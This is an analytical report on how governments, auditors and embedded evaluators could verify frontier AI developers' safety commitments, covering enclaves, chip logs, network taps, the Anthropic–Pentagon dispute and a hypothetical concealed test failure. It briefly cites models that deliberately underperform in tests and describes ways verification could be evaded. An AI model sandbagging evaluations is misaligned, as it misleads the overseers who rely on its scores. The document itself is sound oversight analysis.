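The enclaves on the customer-facing servers matter because the hash of a stored file doesn't show what the servers are running. *Who Audits the Auditor?* (2026), a paper on fraud-detection systems, gives the example of a hacked server that runs a different model.

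Developers often compress a model after testing to make it cheaper to run, which changes its hash so that it no longer matches the tested model's. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) solves this by having an enclave compress the model and sign a statement linking the old hash to the new one. But the compressed model may behave differently, so it would be safer to test the version that customers will use.

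### What a matching hash leaves unproved

A "yes" in this example doesn't cover the model's hidden instructions, filters and tools. A model that failed a hacking task in May might succeed in June if given internet access. The developer could include these settings in the hash, but it would then need a new check whenever it changed one. The developer could also alter the model's behaviour undetected by loading a small file of extra weights, unless the enclave hashes everything it loads.

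The developer might also run a second model on undeclared servers, which inspectors can't detect by randomly sampling the declared ones. For example, it could give an untested model to a few favoured customers or to its own engineers.

The test itself may be poor. Scher and Thiergart warn that evaluation methods may be too immature to establish many important properties of a model, even if the security problems are solved. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that deliberately underperform in tests. An enclave would still sign the misleadingly low score.

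Outsiders can sometimes detect from a model's answers that it has been swapped for another. *IMMACULATE* (2026) evaluates one auditing method by secretly replacing a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with an 8-billion-parameter one. However, many checks need internal data or an honest provider, according to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026). Tests that use only a model's answers can show that two models behave similarly overall, but not which one produced a particular answer (*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, 2025). Such tests would probably have difficulty detecting a model that differs from the tested one only in how well it hacks.

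### Pilots and prototypes

In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined tested an enclave with staff from Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). GPT-2, a public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's secret model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret test. Both organisations reviewed and signed the code before it ran. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call, including 71 seconds of computing. People spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

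Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built a prototype of the testing stage in 2025. They ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests on a small Llama model in an Amazon enclave. The enclave could not use AI chips, so they had to compress the model heavily to run it on ordinary processors. The compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on an AI chip.

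It was also slow and expensive. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, compared with 202 on the AI chip, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. A hacking test in which the model wrote 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the chip. Most of the extra cost came from using ordinary processors, and the enclave itself only about doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on AI chips to cost perhaps five times as much as normal use.

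The prototype also required everyone to trust Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on hardware from several manufacturers, so that breaking one enclave wouldn't be enough to fake the result. But each enclave would hold a copy of the weights, so an attacker would need to break only one to steal the model.

In August 2026, the auditing institute AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute ran the first test with real secrets on both sides, using unpublished questions to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Neither institute could see the weights, and Google could see neither the questions nor the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Google DeepMind (2026) also called the test a world first and stressed that it kept the questions from contaminating later models.

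This is an advance, but OpenMined makes the software and Google made the model, so neither is a neutral judge of the pilot. Flash-Lite was a small model that Google had released the year before. The enclaves also ran in Google's own cloud, so Google, which might have wanted to see the questions, controlled physical access to the machines. Enclaves are weakest against attackers with that access.

These pilots show that a tester and a developer can run an agreed test without revealing their secrets to each other. Methods for checking the servers that customers use are less advanced. Schnabl and colleagues designed a protocol in which each answer comes with signed proof of which model produced it, but their measurements cover only the tests. A serious hacking evaluation would also be harder, because the model would need tools and a practice network inside the enclave.

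### Logs of chip use and devices around the chips

To find an undeclared second model, a verifier needs to know what all the chips were doing. A log of chip use records which job ran on which chips, when, and with what code. The verifier can add up the chip-hours, as in the example of the paused developer, and check whether any are unaccounted for.

The developer writes the log, so an inspector also has to check some entries. One way is to rerun part of a job and see whether the results match. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method in which the company records hashes of its intermediate results and the client repeats selected parts of the work in an enclave. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the client has to accept small discrepancies, which could leave some room for cheating.

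Baker and colleagues describe three layers of hardware that could make such checks harder to evade.

The on-chip layer uses features built into the AI chips. With secure boot, a chip runs only approved system software, and that software could make the chip sign a certificate for every job. In a stricter version, the chip would refuse forbidden jobs, so whoever controls the approvals could shut down a company's computers. This layer gives the most detailed view of the chips' work, but it depends on the chip maker, and security features have often failed. In 2024, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's enclave and related technologies. Many flaws can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

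Network taps are separate devices that record samples of the data passing between chips or servers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting them at the edge of a data centre instead. There, a tap would hash all data entering or leaving, and the verifier would receive only the hashes. Optical splitters would let the developer watch the same signal and confirm that nothing else was getting out. Later, the verifier could pick some hashes and require the developer to send the original data to a sealed facility for checking. As with samples of user conversations, a few thousand random checks would probably be enough to catch a false record, even if only one in 1,000 were false.

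The device would make it hard to send a secretly trained model out over the network, but it wouldn't stop the training itself. Guards would still have to stop people from carrying the model out on a disk. Cankaya and colleagues have only a design, but they think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device from it in a few months.

The last layer is analogue sensors, which measure things like power use and heat. The verifier compares the readings with those the declared jobs should produce. Researchers have begun to collect the necessary data. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), for example, uses measurements from an instrumented Nvidia H200 chip. These laboratory conditions still differ greatly from those in a data centre with 100,000 chips and an owner who wants to manipulate the readings.

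Scher and Thiergart would restrict the chips rather than interpret their signals. They suggest giving a group of, say, 128 chips fast links to one another but a very slow link to everything else. Developers could still use the group to answer customers' questions, but they couldn't efficiently use it as part of a large training run. This needs only small changes to existing equipment, but installing and guarding them requires physical access. Scher and Thiergart thought the vast majority of the methods in their 2024 report were years from use. The UN board collected expert estimates of what hardware verification between states would take, which ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

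| Method | What the verifier receives | What the two sides must trust | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed access | Whatever the host leaves uncovered | The inspector's discretion; the host's records | In treaty rules for chemical weapons; proposed for AI |
| Information barrier | A yes or no | The design of the box and the random choice between copies | Demonstrated on a weapon component |
| Test on the developer's premises | Test results and what the tester sees | The tester; the developer's machines | Possible now |
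| Secure enclave | An agreed result | The hardware maker; the program | Piloted on a small commercial model |
| Hash of the weights | A 64-character code | Whatever computes the hash on the server | Hashing is routine; checking a frontier developer's public service is a proposal |
| Log of chip use | Job records or a total | The developer, unless the verifier re-runs samples | Proposed, with early experiments |
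| On-chip features | Signed job certificates | The chip maker and its suppliers | Partly in existing chips, with weak security |
| Network taps | Hashes or samples of traffic | The device's design; the guards | Proposed |
| Analogue sensors | Power and other readings | The sensors; the model of normal use | Laboratory measurements |

### Controls on people

All these methods depend on the people who write the programs, guard the rooms and install the sensors. An insider with broad access could defeat even an excellent enclave by swapping the agreed program for another, so the organisations involved still need ordinary security.

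Compartmentation gives each person only the information their task requires. The specialists who write the hacking questions don't need to know which company's model will be tested, and the officials who receive the "yes" or "no" don't need to see the questions. The CIA's loss of its hacking tools shows the risk of giving staff access to material they don't need.

Two-person access means that nobody can approve a program, export a result or open a sealed server alone. It works best if the two people come from opposite sides, as in the 2024 pilot, where both organisations had to sign the code. Each person should use a physical key, because passwords are easy to borrow. Edward Snowden, for example, used his colleagues' passwords. Two people who conspire can still defeat this control.

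In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes the hash of the one before it, so altering entry 40 breaks its link to entry 41. The verifier has to keep a copy of the latest hash, or the developer could rewrite the whole log undetected. The log also has to cover every route to the data, which the FBI's records of its searches did not.

Outside security tests show whether the other controls work. Academics who study hardware security told Baker and colleagues that chip companies rarely ask leading research laboratories to attack their products. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, which concerns misuse of its models, found that open reward programmes bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams can find subtler flaws. Both would be useful for testing enclaves and sensors. Testers should also try to carry a hidden disk past the guards.

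The verifier's own systems also need to be secure. In October 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published an update on security changes to its evaluations of frontier models and the work that remained.

When testers break an enclave, the verifier must stop accepting its signatures and repeat any checks that relied on them. Schnabl and colleagues include the enclave's software version in every signed statement so that the verifier can find the affected results.

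## Choosing between intelligence-led, civilian and independent verification

Even with good technical checks, somebody has to choose the tests, judge the results and respond when a developer has broken a commitment. A government could give this work to an intelligence agency, to a civilian body that gets help from intelligence agencies, or to private auditors with security clearances. Several governments could also set up an international body and supply it with information.

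None of these arrangements fully exists yet. The NSA's role under Executive Order 14409 is close to the first, but the agency assesses what models can do, not whether developers keep their promises. The EU's AI Office has most of the powers the second would need, but no formal intelligence support. The outside evaluators now working with Anthropic and OpenAI resemble the third, and the IAEA is the obvious model for the fourth. The table describes how each would probably work for an American developer.

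| | Intelligence agency | Civilian body with intelligence support | Auditors with clearances | International body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gathers evidence | The agency, with the developer's consent | Civilian inspectors; agencies add warnings and tips | The auditors, as far as a contract or law lets them | Inspectors; states add what they choose to share |
| Who judges it | The agency's director | The body's own officials | The audit firm | Technical staff, then a board of governments |
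| Who sees it | Cleared officials; perhaps not the developer | The body and the developer; the public gets a report without the secrets | The auditors and the developer's board; the public gets a redacted report | Inspectors and, in part, member governments |
| Who can act on it | The president or another department | The body, if a statute lets it fine companies or give orders | The developer's board; regulators and customers who read the report | The host government; other members by applying pressure |
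| Who can appeal | Hardly anyone | The developer, to a court | The developer, by whatever process the contract provides | The host government, on the developer's behalf |

Even auditors with clearances, who seem the most independent of the government, depend on it because it grants the clearances and can withdraw them. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA who had contradicted his claims about the 2020 election, and suspended the clearances of Krebs's colleagues at the security company SentinelOne. Courts rarely question such decisions, so an audit firm that embarrassed an administration could quickly lose its access to classified work.

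### The case for an agency

Few people, if any, publicly argue that an intelligence agency should check American developers' promises. People who want a larger role for agencies usually mean something narrower. The NSA's Tim Kosiba wants access to all models, largely so that the agency can use and test them. The Institute for Progress wants agencies to watch Chinese developers more closely. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness* that companies can't protect their models from foreign spies without the government's help. Anyone making the case for agencies as verifiers has to build it from premises like these.

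One argument for intelligence-led verification is that agencies already have cleared staff. A serious hacking test may use secret software flaws, and a new verifier might wait months for its employees' clearances. But people outside intelligence agencies hold clearances too, as did the staff of the Huawei centre in Britain, whom Huawei paid. Agencies are also short of people who have trained a frontier model, and those people would be the quickest to spot a fake test record.

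Agencies also have secure buildings and networks. This advantage matters less if the verifier works on the developer's premises or never takes a copy of the weights. It also depends on the people who run the facilities. The CIA lost its hacking tools from a network where staff shared administrator passwords.

A better argument for intelligence-led verification is that intelligence agencies know about foreign threats. A civilian inspector might approve a lock that a foreign service already knows how to open. The agency could warn the inspector without taking over the inspection, but it would withhold warnings that would reveal a source, so the inspector would sometimes approve protection that the agency knew to be inadequate.

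The last premise, that agencies know how to find what people hide, is much stronger for a developer in China than for an American one. Agencies' special methods are interception and secret recruitment, which American law largely keeps them from using on an American company. They would be left with interviews and documents, which tax investigators and fraud examiners are also good at. No American inspector, however, can ask a developer in China for its documents.

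### The case against an agency

An agency's secrecy would prevent the public from judging whether it had checked a developer properly. The best counterargument is that an agency can publish its conclusions. A board chaired by the head of GCHQ's cyber centre, for example, publicly criticised Huawei's engineering every year. That worked because the board had to report, but the executive order does not require the NSA to do the same.

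An agency with several missions may also judge a model by how useful it is to the agency. The NSA, for example, might tolerate weak safeguards in a model it wanted to use for hacking. An agency that depends on a model also has good reason to find its flaws, and separate teams could do the testing and the hacking. But after the Dual_EC_DRBG affair, outsiders will want more than the agency's word that its teams are separate.

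The president could tell an intelligence agency to go easy on a friendly company or to pursue a hostile one. He could do much the same with a civilian body, since the Supreme Court now lets him dismiss the heads of most commissions. Political direction is therefore a concern with any verifier in the executive branch. A civilian body would still be somewhat safer, because a company could challenge its published findings in court.

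Foreign customers may assume that an intelligence agency working inside an AI developer is reading their conversations, much as Iraq assumed that the UN's inspectors were spying on it. Section 702 already gives these customers reason to worry, so verification under an agreement that excluded user data would add little to the actual risk. It might still make them much more suspicious, and foreign competitors would mention it in their sales pitches.

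Finally, verification could give an agency early access to the most powerful models, perhaps with their safeguards removed for testing. Civilian testers already receive such versions. The agency will buy many of the models anyway, but under terms that limit how it can use them. The Pentagon and Anthropic fought over such terms in 2026. An agency with a test copy could run it for purposes that the developer refuses to sell it for, unless the testing agreement forbade this and someone could check.

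### The Pentagon as customer and checker

The dispute was about the purchase of a model. It matters for verification because the government, as a customer, objected to limits that a developer presented as safety commitments.

Anthropic's account comes mainly from its court filings. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company says the Pentagon began using its Claude models in March 2025 under a special usage policy, and in September demanded them for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then dropped every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The talks failed, and in March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, which stopped military contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic considers the designation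 retaliation for its public statements about AI safety and says Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that it was legally owed.

The Pentagon says it can't depend on software that may refuse an order. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said on CNBC that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). "Well, who's in the supply chain for the Department of War besides weapons developers?" he asked. His list is broader than the two bans Anthropic describes, and the public accounts don't explain the difference.

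The courts have split because the Pentagon used two separate laws. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that one designation violated the First Amendment. On 25 September a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the other 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. He saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but thought the law's application depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

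On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Former CIA director Leon Panetta supported the request (Foretek (2026), *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*), and the administration opposed it on 18 November (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a short record from which to predict. The court had announced no decision by early December. The panel had delayed the effect of its ruling, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), but Michael said on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a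 supply chain risk.

A customer may decline a product that doesn't do what it needs, and a commander has good reason to want software that won't refuse in the middle of an operation. But it is a problem if the same institution also verifies the developer's commitments. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so if it checked whether Anthropic kept its promised restrictions, one part of the department would be enforcing limits that another part had called a threat to national security.

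Developers would also face a risk in being candid. The appeals court relied partly on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. If a developer explained its safeguards in detail to a verifier at the Pentagon, the Pentagon could use the explanation as evidence in its next case against the developer.

A civilian verifier would reduce this problem but not remove it, since both would answer to the same president. The roles already overlap to some extent. Michael, who defends the designation on television, also sits on the White House task force and is designing the system developers will use to report incidents.

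The conflict can also favour a developer. CNBC reported that the military used Claude in operations against Iran even after the talks collapsed. A department that relies this heavily on a model might hesitate to publish a finding that would force it to stop using the model.

### Separating the standard from the assessment

Executive Order 14409 combines two other roles that a government could separate. Mingyan Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the order lets the NSA's director both set the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decide which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch a mistake.

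Liu proposes bringing in federally funded research and development centres, which are nonprofit or university-run laboratories that work for the government under long-term contracts. Her candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a national-security centre run by the nonprofit MITRE. They have secure facilities and staff who have worked on AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess.

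Under her plan the Pentagon would designate some of these centres as outside assessors, but cleared federal agencies would keep the final decision. She compares this to FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for government use, in which outside assessors examine a service first. If the NSA set a threshold so high that a model good at breaking into banks fell below it, the mistake might at present go unnoticed. With outside assessors, a centre could object in writing, and the director would have to knowingly overrule it to keep the threshold.

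The proposal makes the assessors independent of developers but not of the government. The Pentagon sponsors several of the centres, and Liu considers their working relationships with the agencies an advantage. A laboratory that gets most of its income from the Pentagon may be reluctant to tell the NSA that the agency's benchmark is poor. Letting congressional staff with security clearances read the assessors' objections would help. The extra step also takes time, and the government has at most 30 days with a model before its first limited release.

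Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to powerful models, since the order contains none. Both changes concern assessing capabilities and choosing partners, so neither would show whether a developer had kept its promises.

### How much assurance an auditor can give

Private auditors could examine the safety commitments directly. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels and recommend the lowest, AAL-1, as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. An AAL-1 audit is time-limited and mainly covers a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

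The levels help readers interpret a clean audit, since a company that passes at AAL-1 may still have misled the auditor. A government that wants to catch deliberate concealment can't currently rely on private audits alone, and there is no indication that an intelligence agency working with the same records would do much better.

Brundage and colleagues also propose rules to keep auditors independent. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between audit work and the industry. Their findings would expire once the system had changed enough to undermine them. These rules would improve any of the four arrangements. The waiting period, for instance, makes as much sense for an NSA official who hopes to work for a developer.

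### Embedded evaluators

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. This is verification in the full sense, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for other developers. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

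Anthropic has given six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators face tighter restrictions. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish.

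The first results show how much redactions can matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR, much as they would an intelligence agency that cited secret evidence. However, METR listed what it could and couldn't discuss, which intelligence agencies seldom do.

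Evaluators also differ in how independent they are. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states the principle that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. Yet Anthropic is paying one evaluator, Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it has a reason to keep a business partner happy. A group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

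OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, on 16 November. Apollo will have six people working inside the company for four months, with access that depends on what each assessment needs. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. That seems right for the pilot, although OpenAI could still expand it.

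In October, OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and frightened staff tell evaluators much less.

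Amodei cites the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks as a precedent for embedded evaluators. However, American bank supervisors are public officials with legal powers, and the bank does not choose them or edit their reports. Embedded evaluators have none of these protections. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. A law could give them some of these protections, for example by having the government assign them and pay them from a levy on developers.

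### One allegation under the four arrangements

Suppose an American developer has promised to test every model for cyber misuse and publish the results. An engineer alleges that in April the safeguards on a new model failed in 60 of 1,000 attempts, although the company's limit was 10. Managers removed the result, ran an easier test in May and published only that.

The explanation could be innocent, such as the company fixing a bug that made the April test count refusals as failures. A verifier would want to see the April transcripts, the test program before and after the change, and the messages in which managers discussed it.

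If the engineer goes to the NSA, the agency may listen, but the tip doesn't entitle it to break into the company's systems. With the company's consent, its specialists could read the transcripts and probably recognise a bug within hours. Without consent, the agency could test the released model if it had access, which would show how well the safeguards work now but not what happened in April. The findings might stay classified, in which case the developer couldn't answer them properly and customers wouldn't hear of them. The NSA also has no power to punish the company. If it were negotiating to buy the model, people would doubt its verdict whatever it found.

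A civilian body with the power to demand documents could order the company on the first day to preserve its records, then collect the transcripts and interview the managers separately. The FTC can already do some of this if it suspects the company deceived its customers, and the civilian testing centre could help interpret the results. Intelligence agencies would have a small part, such as checking whether a foreign service had forged the engineer's documents. The company could contest the finding in court, which would be fair but could take a year or more, and the company might have replaced the model by then.

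Embedded auditors could start the same afternoon, because they would already have accounts on the company's systems. Their findings would depend on their access. An auditor at AAL-1 might read only the company's test report, which leaves out April. One with access to the job logs could see that 1,000 attempts ran that month and ask where the results went. But Apollo's agreement with OpenAI doesn't let Apollo publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Under such terms, the auditor couldn't publish the engineer's story if the managers had deleted the logs and refused to confirm it, though it could say that the company had refused. A law could require auditors to refer suspected concealment to the civilian body, which could demand the backups.

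The verifier might also be able to prove that the company hid a failure but not determine how dangerous the model is. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it is "very difficult" to learn much from test results beyond the settings of the test. Proof of the concealment is still enough to show that the company broke its commitment, because it promised to publish its results.

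An international body would be the slowest. A government would have to pass on the allegation, the United States would have to admit inspectors, and a board of governments would then discuss their findings. A rival state might also have sent the tip to embarrass an American company. But if the developer is Chinese and American intelligence has intercepted the managers' messages, an international inspectorate might be the only body that could ask to see the April transcripts, provided China had agreed to inspections. If China refused, the inspectorate could report the refusal but still wouldn't know what had happened in April.
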